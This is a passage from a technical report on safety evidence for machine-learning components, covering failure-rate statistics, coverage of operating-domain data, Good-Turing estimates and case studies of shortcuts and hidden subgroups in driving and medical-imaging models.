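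The third assumption is that the component stays the same. A retrained network is a new component, and Koopman points out that every software update potentially invalidates previous experience. Changes on the road, such as new kinds of vehicles, can also invalidate that experience, even if the network is not retrained.

If Waymo's fleet received a new model every month, each version would drive about 17 million miles at the current pace. Even with no deaths in that distance, the 95% upper limit would be 18 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 16 times the human rate. About 12 injury crashes in the same distance would give an upper limit of about 117 per 100 million miles, well below the benchmark of 380. Frequent updates therefore leave useful evidence about common crashes but not about fatal ones, unless results from older versions also count.

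Miles driven before a system was retrained should count as evidence for the new version only if that version is shown to be no worse. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount, and that running the program for a long time without a failure caused by the repair seems to be the only way to gain confidence in it. Developers who retrain after an accident therefore can't delete the accident from the record and keep all the earlier miles.

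Reliability growth models try to account for repairs by fitting a trend to the failures before them. Butler and Finelli applied one to a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 98% to 0.08% as testers removed bugs. On this trend, the program would reach the required level once 23 bugs had been removed, but testers would need about 340,000 years to find the last one. The bugs that cause the most failures turn up first, so each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini studied, total test time after 40 failures was 22 times the mean time to failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times.

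### Conservative Bayesian inference

Assessors usually know something about a system before they test it, and Bayesian inference lets them use that knowledge. They first assign a probability to each possible failure rate, creating a distribution called the prior. The test results then shift probability towards the rates that would make those results likely. The prior is the weak point, because nobody can justify an exact probability for every possible rate.

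In conservative Bayesian inference, developed largely by researchers at City, University of London, assessors need to state only a limited prior belief that they can defend. The method uses the least favourable prior consistent with that belief.

Suppose a driverless shuttle may fail dangerously on at most one trip in 10,000. From earlier evidence, the assessors are 90% confident that it does much better and fails on at most one trip in 100,000. The least favourable prior puts the 90% at exactly one in 100,000, the worst rate their statement allows. It puts the other 10% just above one in 10,000, where the shuttle breaks the requirement but has the best chance of hiding it. After n trips without a dangerous failure, the confidence that the shuttle meets the requirement is at least

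0.9 × (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ / [0.9 × (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ + 0.1 × (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ]

This confidence reaches 95% after about 8,300 trips, compared with about 30,000 under the 3/n rule. The two percentages mean different things, since the Bayesian one is a degree of belief about this shuttle and the other describes how often a test would mislead. The number of trips also depends on the initial confidence. Assessors who start at 50% instead of 90% need about 32,700 trips, more than under the 3/n rule.

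For conventional software, assessors can sometimes start from the probability that a program has no faults. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) examines this kind of judgement. Bensalem and colleagues consider this approach unsuitable for learned models, because failures are so easy to find that a perfect model seems unlikely. The shuttle example doesn't assume perfection, but somebody still has to justify the 90%, and a test with no failures would be weak justification if the data lacked heavy rain.

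The method also can't show that a system meets the highest reliability targets. Littlewood and Strigini give an example in which assessors want an even chance of a million failure-free hours but will test for only a thousand, so they essentially have to believe in the million hours before testing starts. Such beliefs deserve caution, since Strigini (2025) observes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that intensive, expensive analyses claiming very rare accidents are often wrong.

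### Separate estimates for each situation

An overall failure rate can hide a dangerous weakness, like the imaginary detector's trouble with umbrellas. In *CUBICS* (August 2026), Herd, Kelly and Trapp proposed a framework that keeps a separate estimate for each situation in the operating domain. A situation is a combination of conditions, such as rain, high wind and night, so three yes-or-no conditions give eight situations.

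For each one, the framework counts r successes and s failures and divides belief into three parts:

- belief that the component works = r / (r + s + 2)
- belief that it fails = s / (r + s + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The expected success rate is the first part plus half the uncertainty, if the assessors have no reason to expect success more than failure or the reverse. When the situation is unclear, CUBICS divides the evidence among the possible situations. If there is an 80% chance that it was raining when a failure happened, CUBICS adds 0.8 of a failure to the rain estimate and 0.2 to the dry one.

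Herd and colleagues tested the idea on an object detector trained with BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 labelled images from American roads. They counted how many of the labelled people in the dataset's validation images the detector found.

| Situation | Found | Missed | Expected success rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
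| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The pooled figure badly overstates how well the detector works in fog at dawn or dusk, despite its apparent precision. CUBICS can also combine the estimates for each situation into an overall one, weighted by how often each situation occurs. In this experiment, the combined success rate was the same 0.653, but its uncertainty was 21 times that of the pooled figure, because it accounted for the poorly tested situations and for doubt about how often each situation occurs.

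Engineers can use the separate estimates to decide what to do next. The model needs work if its success rate is low with little uncertainty, and more tests if the rate is good but highly uncertain. Herd and colleagues suggest that the fog result would justify restricting the model's use in fog or collecting more data there. The result is based on only 22 people, some of whom may have been in the same picture, which would weaken the evidence further. Still, it is so far below the pooled figure that chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

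The method saves data by directing tests to where they are most needed, but it doesn't lower the number of trials needed to show that failures are rare. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 situations. Showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 in every situation would take about three million trials in total, all without failure, and some situations hardly ever occur. Assigning results to the wrong situation also distorts estimates most where data are scarce. When Herd and colleagues moved some clear-day results into the fog group, even small amounts visibly raised the fog group's estimated success rate.

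CUBICS also counts every miss equally, although missing a person close to the car is worse than missing one far away. It assumes that the failure rate within a situation stays constant, so old results can make a changed component look better than it is. Its overall estimate covers only the situations that engineers thought to define.

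## Measuring whether data cover the operating domain

Separate failure estimates for each situation help only if the test data include every situation. Engineers compare the data with the stated operating domain to check that the data are complete (no relevant combination is missing) and representative (the proportions are right).

Neither property guarantees the other. Suppose 70% of the pedestrians a car meets are in dry weather and 80% in daylight. Two teams each collect 1,000 images.

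| | Dry day | Dry night | Wet day | Wet night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Team B | 500 | 200 | 300 | 0 |

Team A's data are complete for these conditions but not representative, because half of the images show wet weather and half show night. Team B has 700 dry images and 800 daytime ones, so its data match both targets, but it has no images from wet nights. If weather and light are independent, 6% of the pedestrians the car encounters will be out on a wet night.

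Even a perfect random sample can be incomplete. A condition that affects one pedestrian in 100,000 will be missing from about 99% of samples of 1,000 pedestrians. If the developers add extra examples of it so that the network can learn it, the data become less representative. In testing, they can correct for this by weighting each condition's result by how common the condition is, as the CUBICS framework does.

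### Comparing data with a target

Engineers first list the parameters that describe the domain, such as weather, light and distance. For each parameter they set a target distribution, which states what share of the data should have each value. They then divide the parameter's range into intervals called bins, count the examples in each bin, and compare each bin's share of the data with the target.

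If the bins are too wide, a single bin for rain could hold a thousand pictures of drizzle and none of a downpour. If they are very narrow, many will be nearly empty.

*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, German Aerospace Center, August 2026) recommends basing targets on real-world data where possible, then on representative simulations, then on assumptions from physics or statistics, and finally on expert knowledge or existing standards. If none of these is available, the team should mark the parameter as undefined and investigate further.

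Suppose the target for weather is 50% dry, 30% light rain and 20% heavy rain, but the data are 80% dry, 15% light rain and 5% heavy rain. No bin is empty, so only the proportions are wrong. One measure of the mismatch is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. With P for the target shares and Q for the shares in the data, it is

D = Σ P × ln(P/Q) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.15) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.05) ≈ 0.25

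Another is an effect size called Cramér's V. For this kind of comparison it is

V = √[Σ (Q − P)²/P] = √(0.18 + 0.075 + 0.1125) ≈ 0.61

Both measures are zero when the data match the target exactly. Stefani and colleagues propose these grades:

| Grade | Divergence | V |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | below 0.05 | below 0.10 |
| Good | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| Moderate | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.30 |
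| Poor | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.40 |
| Fail | 0.50 or more | 0.40 or more |

The weather data therefore rate as moderate on divergence but fail on V. Most of this disagreement comes from how the grade thresholds are set. For small mismatches, the divergence is about half the square of V. Failure begins at a V of 0.40, which corresponds to a divergence of about 0.08, and that divergence is graded as good.

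The formulas also treat nearly empty bins differently. As the share of heavy rain in the data falls towards zero, its term under the square root in V never exceeds 0.2, but its term in the divergence grows without limit. This can reverse the results. Suppose the target is 50% dry, 44% rain and 6% fog, and the data are 53% dry and 47% rain, with no fog. V is 0.25, which is moderate. The divergence would be infinite, so Stefani and colleagues replace an empty bin's share with one in a million. The divergence is then about 0.60, which is a fail.

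They recommend requiring at least one example in every bin, and then acceptable results on both measures. A team should also choose its bins and thresholds before looking at the data, since a different choice can turn a fail into a pass.

### What 1.97 million rows of flight data contained

Stefani and colleagues tried the method on data for two neural networks that advise pilots on avoiding other aircraft, one with horizontal maneuvers and the other by climbing or descending. The data were 1.97 million rows from earlier simulations that had not been designed to cover the operating domain.

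They first tried the chi-squared test, which European aviation guidance lists as a possible method. The test adds up (observed count − expected count)²/expected count over all the bins and rejects the data if the total is too large to be due to chance. But the total grows with the number of rows. Suppose the weather shares were 50.2%, 29.9% and 19.9% against targets of 50%, 30% and 20%, a difference too small to worry about. In 1,000 rows the total would be about 0.02, far below the usual limit of 6 for three bins. In 1.97 million rows it would be about 32, and the test would reject the data. V divides out the number of rows and is 0.004 in both cases.

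The study found the same problem with the time left until the two aircraft are closest. This time counts down steadily and the simulator records it at regular intervals, so its distribution is almost perfectly even. The test still rejected uniformity for every number of bins the study used. The test also assumes independent samples, but successive rows from one simulated flight are closely related.

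The divergence gave more useful results. The table shows six of the eight parameters.

| Parameter | Assumed target | Bins filled | Divergence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | normal | 89.65% | 1.04 | fail |
| Own climb or descent rate | normal | 64.35% | 1.55 | fail |
| Time to closest approach (vertical network) | uniform | 100% | 0.0002 | excellent |
| Distance to the other aircraft | uniform | 100% | 0.02 | excellent |
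| Bearing of the other aircraft | uniform | 99.41% | 1.12 | fail |
| Relative heading | uniform | 95.29% | 1.16 | fail |

Relative altitude could range from 2,800 feet below to 2,800 feet above. The data filled almost 90% of the bins, but most rows were within 500 feet of zero, whereas the target was spread over the whole range. A team that checked only for empty bins would have missed how uneven the data were.

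The study gives altitude a V of 0.17, which counts as good, but that figure and the grades seem to use different scales. The study's formula divides the chi-squared total by the number of rows, while its discussion describes a further division by the degrees of freedom, which would be 99 for 100 bins. The published values fit the discussion better. Without the further division, altitude would have a V of about 1.7, and all four parameters that fail on divergence would also fail on V.

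The data themselves may not have been at fault. The targets were assumptions based on expert knowledge and engineering judgement. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that real encounters cluster around small altitude differences, so the altitude result partly reflects a target that was too broad. The thresholds are also rules of thumb, with no demonstrated link to how often a network fails.

### Combinations of conditions

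Checking one parameter at a time can't reveal Team B's missing wet nights, so engineers also need to check combinations. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Ten parameters with five values each have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations, too many for any team to photograph.

Pairwise coverage requires only that every value of each parameter appears at least once with every value of each other parameter. Ten parameters with five values each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, for a total of 1,125. One image covers 45 of these combinations, so pairwise coverage requires at least 25 images. Even several times that number would be feasible.

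The saving comes at the cost of missing problems that need three or more conditions together. These four tests cover every pair of values for weather, light and umbrellas:

| Test | Weather | Light | Umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dry | day | no |
| 2 | dry | night | yes |
| 3 | rain | day | yes |
| 4 | rain | night | no |

None of the four tests shows an umbrella on a rainy night. If the detector fails only when rain, darkness and an umbrella occur together, it will pass all four. Requiring every combination of three values would catch this failure, but with ten parameters of five values each, the number of combinations to cover rises from 1,125 pairs to 15,000 triples.

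In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) use a general version called k-projection coverage, where k is the number of parameters considered together. A tool can list the missing combinations and propose new data that would fill the most gaps. Some proposals, such as sunshine with snow and a rainbow, are hard to find in reality, so somebody has to filter them. Sahu and Carlan also check whether the component performs worse with the new data, since a drop means the data have exposed a weakness. They combined several such methods to extend the test data for a stop sign recogniser and a railway track detector, and measured performance fell in both cases.

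The German Aerospace Center team has also tried to cover every combination. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) divided the five inputs of a vertical collision-avoidance system into bins, which gave 55,296,000 combinations. Treating the other aircraft's climb rate and the system's previous advice as single values reduced the number to 192,000.

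They then removed cases that could not lead to a collision. An aircraft climbing at 3,200 feet a minute gains about 530 feet in ten seconds. If another aircraft is flying level 1,000 feet above it, the two can't come dangerously close in that time. Removing such cases, and those in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically, left 76,416 combinations.

The 1.97 million rows covered 2,001 of them, or 2.6%. The parameter ranges differ somewhat from those in the August study, but the rows come from the same earlier simulations. Data can cover most of every parameter's range and still miss almost all the combinations.

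The reduction also needs scrutiny because, although physics sets the limit on climb rate, the much larger cut from 55 million combinations to 192,000 rests on judgement. A combination now counts as covered when the data contain only one of the nine possible previous advisories, even though the previous advisory is one of the system's inputs. Bad advice could also bring two aircraft that are moving apart back towards each other. A single row of data is enough to cover a combination, and Stefani and colleagues describe this as evidence that somebody has tested the combination, not that the system behaves correctly there.

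### Estimating how much is still unseen

A list of missing combinations doesn't show how often the system will meet them. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, gives the probability that the next observation will show a condition absent from the data:

probability of a new condition ≈ f₁/n

Here n is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of conditions that occur exactly once. Any observation could have come last, and it would then have been new if no other observation showed the same condition. That is true of exactly f₁ of the n observations, so f₁/n is a reasonable estimate of the probability that the next observation will show a new condition.

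Suppose a team records 10,000 pedestrians and sorts them by weather, light, clothing and what they are carrying. If 120 combinations occur only once, about 1.2% of the pedestrians the car meets next will have a combination missing from the data. A car that passes ten pedestrians an hour will meet such a pedestrian about every eight hours.

The estimate assumes that the observations are independent and come from the conditions of use. If the crews recorded only in dry weather, the estimate applies only to dry weather. Counting video frames instead of people violates the independence assumption. If each person appears in 30 frames, hardly any combination occurs just once, so the estimate drops to nearly zero and the data look complete.

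Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extended the idea in April to conditions with some examples but too few. They define blind-spot mass as

B = Σ P(x) × [1 if the data contain fewer than m examples of x, otherwise 0]

where P(x) is the probability of meeting condition x in use, and m is the number of examples the team considers necessary. A blind-spot mass of 0.2 means that one in five situations will be of a kind with too little data. A second version multiplies each term by the harm a mistake would do, so that a shortage of examples of people falling can count for more than a shortage of people walking.

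With a threshold of five examples, the blind-spot mass was about 95% in two datasets, one of 1,674 short recordings from wrist-worn motion sensors and the other of 275 hospital admissions sorted by main diagnosis.

These results are weaker evidence than they look. Pal and colleagues took each condition's share of the sample as its probability instead of using the Good-Turing estimate, so any unseen condition has a probability of zero. The hospital figure therefore means that about 261 of the 275 admissions had a main diagnosis that occurred no more than four times in the sample. This is unsurprising with such a small sample and so many possible diagnoses.

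The figure also depends on how finely the team divides the conditions. In a public set of 1,533 motion recordings, sorting by activity gave 14 conditions, adding the sensor's tilt gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. The average number of recordings per condition fell from about 110 to 20, and the blind-spot mass rose although the data had not changed. So although both studies arrived at 95%, their agreement is poor evidence that such a figure is typical of machine learning in general.

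Pal and colleagues also say that blind-spot mass sets a ceiling on accuracy. If a component is right 99% of the time in well-covered conditions and 80% of the time in the others, and B is 0.2, its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 80% = 95.2%. But the 80% has to come from a test, because a detector may do perfectly well on a coat colour it has seen only three times if coat colour makes little difference to its answer. Blind-spot mass is therefore more useful for deciding where to collect data than for predicting accuracy.

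### What existing tools can do

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned MLEAP, a two-year project, to examine the available methods. The project's final report, *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), gives the views of the contractors: Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. They reviewed more than 80 publications and tried selected methods on three aviation tasks: finding damage in photographs of aircraft, transcribing air traffic control speech, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft.

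They concluded that data quality management is an immature field. Almost no tools measured completeness or representativeness directly, and the general tools gave vague results that needed expert interpretation. No single method was sufficient, and few worked on all types of data. Comparing two data sets was fairly easy, but judging whether a data set matches the real world remained an open problem, because it requires knowing the full range and distribution of what the system will encounter.

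In tests on damage photographs, a commercial tool flagged three labels as wrong, but all three were correct. The check was unreliable because the contractors had to run the tool on images the model had already been trained on. The tool was more useful for finding near-duplicates, which made up 143 of the 3,659 training images of dents.

There were only 37 images of lightning damage. The contractors used a standard method to reduce each damaged area to two numbers and plotted the results. The points were widely scattered, which could mean either that the images were unrepresentative of a narrow range of damage or that they covered a wide range poorly, and the plot could not show which.

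The contractors recommend combining several methods, some applied before training and some after, and documenting why the chosen methods are adequate. If the data still fall short, a team can narrow the operating domain. For example, a company without enough images of heavy rain could forbid using its detector in those conditions, provided the car can detect when the rain is too heavy.

### Conditions that never enter the data

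All these measures depend on the list of parameters. If the list omits umbrellas, the pedestrian data can fill every bin for weather, light and distance, match every target and cover every pair, while containing almost no umbrellas. The Good-Turing estimate doesn't help, because it counts a woman with an umbrella the same as any other pedestrian in the rain.

The collision-avoidance data have a gap of this kind because, in the simulations, only one aircraft manoeuvred to avoid a collision while the other flew level. Stefani and colleagues therefore set the other aircraft's climb rate to zero in their description of the domain. That is reasonable for demonstrating the method, but coverage figures based on this description cannot show that climbing and descending intruders are missing. In a real project, engineers should write the description from the intended use, before they see the data.

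Sometimes engineers know about a condition but can't record it. For *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners from nine organisations, most of them in the car industry. One, who managed a product that analyses data from vehicle fleets, said the most severe crashes destroy the vehicle's recording equipment, so the data never reach the company. A team could study 10,000 crashes and still lack the most important tenth, which this practitioner said accounted for 95% of fatal accidents.

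The percentages come from one person's account, but the problem does not depend on them. Collecting more data in the same way won't fill the gap, because each additional severe crash destroys its recorder. The recorded crashes may be consistent with one another, so comparing them may not reveal that any are missing. Police or insurance records could show how many severe crashes are missing, but they can't replace the lost sensor data.

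### Simulated data for rare cases

Simulation can supply cases that are too rare or dangerous to record. A programmer can place a pedestrian with a tilted umbrella in front of a simulated car thousands of times, at different distances and in different light. The simulator also provides the pedestrian's exact position, so nobody has to label the images by hand. One practitioner interviewed by Gopinath and colleagues used artificial scenarios for rare cases. Another trusted simulated distances more than distances measured outdoors, because the real measurements were unreliable.

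Simulated data can fill the bins without adding the variety that the bins are supposed to represent. Suppose a team has 40 real pictures of pedestrians under umbrellas and uses them to generate 10,000 more. The count for umbrellas rises to 10,040. But if all 40 people held their umbrellas upright, the new pictures may contain no tilted ones, and the detector may still miss a pedestrian who tilts theirs. A practitioner told Gopinath and colleagues that data generated from a few real samples cluster around those samples and leave the boundaries between classes poorly covered.

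Something similar may have happened with the lightning damage in the report for EASA. After the contractors added altered copies of existing images, the points on the plot formed a clear and fairly even pattern, which they took as a sign that this had worked. But the copies all came from the same few photographs, so the plot looked better even though nobody had photographed any new damage.

A simulator built from physical rules can go beyond the recorded examples, but it varies only what its programmers chose to vary. Its images may also differ from real ones in ways that people don't notice but that affect a network's output. One of the practitioners doubted whether images rendered by neural networks capture real conditions, and another held generated data to different standards for training and for validation.

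Teams should record which examples are real and which are simulated, and report coverage separately for each. They also need some real examples of a rare condition to check the simulator. If a detector finds 95% of simulated pedestrians under umbrellas but only 70% of real ones, running more simulated tests will make the 95% figure more precise but no closer to the real rate.

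## How gaps in the data become wrong decisions

A detector may work well in a condition that is rare in its training data, or it may fail there almost every time. Engineers can't tell which by counting examples, because the outcome depends on what the network learned from them. Training can sacrifice accuracy on rare cases, or produce a network that relies on a clue that works only in the training data. The network may also do badly on one group of cases within a label, which the label's overall accuracy can hide. Or it may learn one of several rules that fit the training data equally well but give different results on other data. Much of the controlled evidence comes from medical imaging, where researchers can test a model on stored X-rays from another hospital without putting patients at risk.

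### Why training sacrifices rare cases

Training reduces a network's average loss over all the training examples. If 2% of the examples show heavy rain, those examples make up only 2% of the terms in that average.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate in common cases | 1% | 2% |
| Error rate in rare cases | 40% | 10% |
| Accuracy if 2% of cases are rare | 98.2% | 97.8% |
| Accuracy if 20% of cases are rare | 91.2% | 96.4% |

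With 2% rare cases in the training data, version A has the better average, so training tends to favour it. Its accuracy is 0.98 × 99% + 0.02 × 60% = 98.2%, which doesn't show that it gets two in five rare cases wrong. If the share of rare cases rises to 20%, its accuracy falls to 91.2%, although the network hasn't changed. Version B is the better choice once rare cases exceed about 3.2%.

When two kinds of image look too much alike, a network will inevitably misclassify some of them. Suppose the training data contain 40 pedestrians under umbrellas and 400 café parasols that the network can't tell apart. Calling them all parasols produces 40 errors, while calling them all pedestrians produces 400, so the network achieves the lowest average error by missing all 40 pedestrians. The National Academies described this weakness when they found that learned components rely on "statistical assumptions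 that discount rare events".

Hip fractures show a similar pattern. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network that detects them on X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital. The network found 98.1% of 643 fractures, including 99.7% of the most common type (half of the total). But it found only 91.1% of fractures across the neck of the thigh bone (13% of the total) and 90.0% of subtle fractures (6%). Rarity was probably only part of the reason, because the network found 95.7% of another type that made up 5% of the total. The study did not vary the number of training examples, so it can't separate the effects of rarity and difficulty.

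The same uncertainty applies to the road detector in the CUBICS experiment, which did badly in fog at dawn or dusk.

*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models* (Kale and Bajwa, 2026) tested five larger, more broadly trained open models that take an image and a question and reply in text. The 6,048 test questions came from ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They covered seven findings, each with 432 X-rays that showed it and 432 that did not. One finding was pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which can kill within hours if untreated. The table leaves out one of the five models, which answered "no" to almost every question.

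| Model | Accuracy over all findings | Collapsed lungs detected |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 69.8% | 37.7% |
| Lingshu-7B | 62.0% | 67.1% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 53.4% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.8% | 0% |

A hospital that chose the model with the best overall accuracy would get one that misses most collapsed lungs. Lingshu detected far more of them, but with more false alarms. On a second dataset, in which radiologists had outlined every collapse, Lingshu detected 86.1% with a false alarm rate of 25.0%, while MedGemma detected 47.0% with a false alarm rate of 4.9%.

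HuatuoGPT and Qwen answered "no" to every question about a collapsed lung, often with a fluent description of healthy lungs. Qwen's average confidence in these answers was 97.6%, but only half of them were correct. If a doctor relied on a wrong "no", the model's miss would become an integrity failure.

Increasing model size helped MedGemma much more than Qwen. MedGemma's detection rate rose from 37.7% at 4 billion parameters to 56.5% at 27 billion, while Qwen's rose from zero at 7 billion to 4.4% at 72 billion. Further medical training also helped, but not reliably. Lingshu and HuatuoGPT are both Qwen models with additional medical training, yet only Lingshu learned to report collapsed lungs.

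Kale and Bajwa also found that a simple classifier could detect collapsed lungs from the failing models' internal values. Those values therefore contained some of the necessary information, but the models' answers did not reflect it. Kale and Bajwa did not establish that a shortage of training examples caused the failure. They tested open models of moderate size, so the largest commercial models may do better.

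The balanced test at least revealed the failure. If only one patient in 1,000 had a collapsed lung, a model that always answered "no" would be 99.9% accurate. Noren, Meldau and Ellenius (2025), in *Critical appraisal of artificial intelligence for rare-event recognition*, warn that models for rare events can look accurate but have little practical value.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but does not reliably predict it in use. The National Academies give the example of a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background to identify bears. It could do well on photographs from the same collection and still mistake a dog in the snow for a bear.

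A model can rely on signs of which hospital a medical image came from, much as it can rely on snow in a photo. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, but in only 1.2% from the NIH and 1.0% from Indiana. They trained one network on the Mount Sinai and NIH data and kept the Indiana data for testing.

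The network was evaluated by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A program could do well on the combined data by ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH one, without using any information about the lungs. About 91% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other X-rays came from the NIH. If we randomly paired a pneumonia X-ray with one of the others, the program would rank the two correctly by hospital in 73% of pairs. In another 25%, both would come from the same hospital, and the program would be right half the time. That gives an AUC of about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861.

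They also trained a network to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. The pneumonia network scored as follows.

| Test X-rays | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The combined score is far above the score for either hospital because recognising the hospital helps only when the test mixes the two. The Indiana score is no lower than the single-hospital scores, so the network probably detected pneumonia from the lungs about as well in Indiana as elsewhere, and the combined score of 0.931 was an overestimate. The Indiana score is uncertain, though, because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia.

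A controlled experiment supports this reading. Zech and colleagues built training sets with 10,000 patients from each of two hospitals and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%, changing only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the network scored about the same in Indiana as at the hospitals it was trained on. When one had 9% and the other 1%, the score on the combined data rose, but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana.

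DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, studied a more extreme case. Developers of several early COVID-19 detectors had taken all their positive X-rays from one source and all the negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources was a perfect clue to the disease. DeGrave and colleagues trained similar detectors on the 112,120 NIH images and 408 positive images gathered from publications and websites. On X-rays from Spain, the detectors lost half their predictive performance.

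The researchers tested one suspected shortcut, the small markers that label the left or right side of the body, by swapping them between a COVID-positive image and a negative one. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose when an image received a marker typical of positive images and fell when it received one typical of negative images. Swapping the markers changed the odds significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size.

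The problem remained when the positive and negative images came from sources that were more alike. Detectors trained on images from a single region of Spain also did well on their own test data and badly elsewhere. Even a good result at a new hospital can be misleading, because some shortcuts also work there. If more men than women have the disease at both the training hospital and the new one, a network can raise its score at both by recognising which X-rays show men.

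Newer medical systems often start from a foundation model, a large network trained on a broad collection of mostly unlabelled images, which developers adapt to particular tasks. Broad training data does not always prevent shortcuts. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten such models for analysing tissue samples. All ten strongly encoded which medical centre an image came from, because centres differ in staining and other procedures. When classifiers built on the models got the type of cancer wrong, it was often because the image resembled images of other cancer types from the same centre.

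Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, measured this effect for individual images. They compared two distances between the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent images:

- a = average distance to the five nearest images with the same diagnosis from other centres
- b = average distance to the five nearest images with a different diagnosis from the same centre
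- margin = (b − a) / (b + a)

Suppose the distance from an image of a tumour to images of tumours at other centres is 0.3, and the distance to images of healthy tissue at its own centre is 0.2. Its margin is (0.2 − 0.3)/(0.2 + 0.3) = −0.2. A negative margin means the centre influences the image's representation more than the disease does.

Grisi and colleagues tested 20 pathology models on 20,400 small images of tissue. The median margin ranged from −0.44 to 0.20 across the models and was positive for 13 of them. The share of images with a zero or negative margin ranged from 9% to 99%. For comparison, they also tested a model trained on everyday photographs. Its median margin of 0.05 was higher than those of 11 of the 20 pathology models, although it was slightly worse at telling tumours from normal tissue.

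They then trained simple classifiers on data in which the centre became an increasingly good clue to the diagnosis. Models with higher margins lost less accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 across three datasets. The correlations were weaker, at 0.64 to 0.85, at centres absent from the training data. The margin is therefore a useful warning of shortcuts, but only those researchers already suspect, because they must first label each image with its centre.

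More data seem to help somewhat. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), Kömen and colleagues found that across 20 pathology models, the amount of training data had a correlation of 0.692 with robustness to differences between centres. None of the models was fully robust.

### Subgroups hidden inside a label

A single label can cover cases that differ in appearance and in their importance to patients. In ChestX-ray14, "pneumothorax" includes both patients who have just arrived with a collapsed lung and patients who already have a chest drain, a tube that removes the trapped air. The drain is often easier to see on the X-ray than the collapsed lung.

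Oakden-Rayner and colleagues saw that this mattered when a radiologist reviewed the mistakes of a network trained on the collection. Many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then labelled the test images for drains so the researchers could score cases with and without drains separately.

| Collapsed lungs | AUC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 |
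| Without a chest drain | 0.77 |

About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected patients who were already receiving treatment. The network was worst at finding collapsed lungs in patients without a drain, who most needed a diagnosis. When it reported a collapsed lung, it was right 90% of the time for images with a drain and 60% for those without.

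Later work confirmed that drains affect performance. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that performance fell on two chest X-ray collections when researchers removed the images with drains. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) links the same shortcut to a known difference in how well networks detect collapsed lungs in men and women. The difference was significant with the natural mix of drains in the data, but not when the researchers balanced the drains. This suggests unequal use of drains caused much of the difference, though a small difference could have remained undetected. Many of these studies use the NIH collection, so they are less independent than their number suggests.

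A model can perform poorly even on a common subgroup. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also studied a network that sorts X-rays of bones and joints into normal and abnormal. Its AUC was 0.98 for images with metal implants, which made up 11% of the abnormal images, but only 0.76 for images with degenerative joint disease, which made up 43%. The disease is harder to see than an implant, and the original labels marked only 60% of the images with the disease as abnormal, so label errors probably contributed to the lower AUC.

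Newer models can also perform worse on hidden subgroups. Kale and Bajwa used the radiologists' outlines to divide collapsed lungs into three equal groups by size. MedGemma detected 39.6% of the smallest group, 46.5% of the middle group and 54.9% of the largest. Lingshu showed no such trend, detecting between 83% and 90% in each group.

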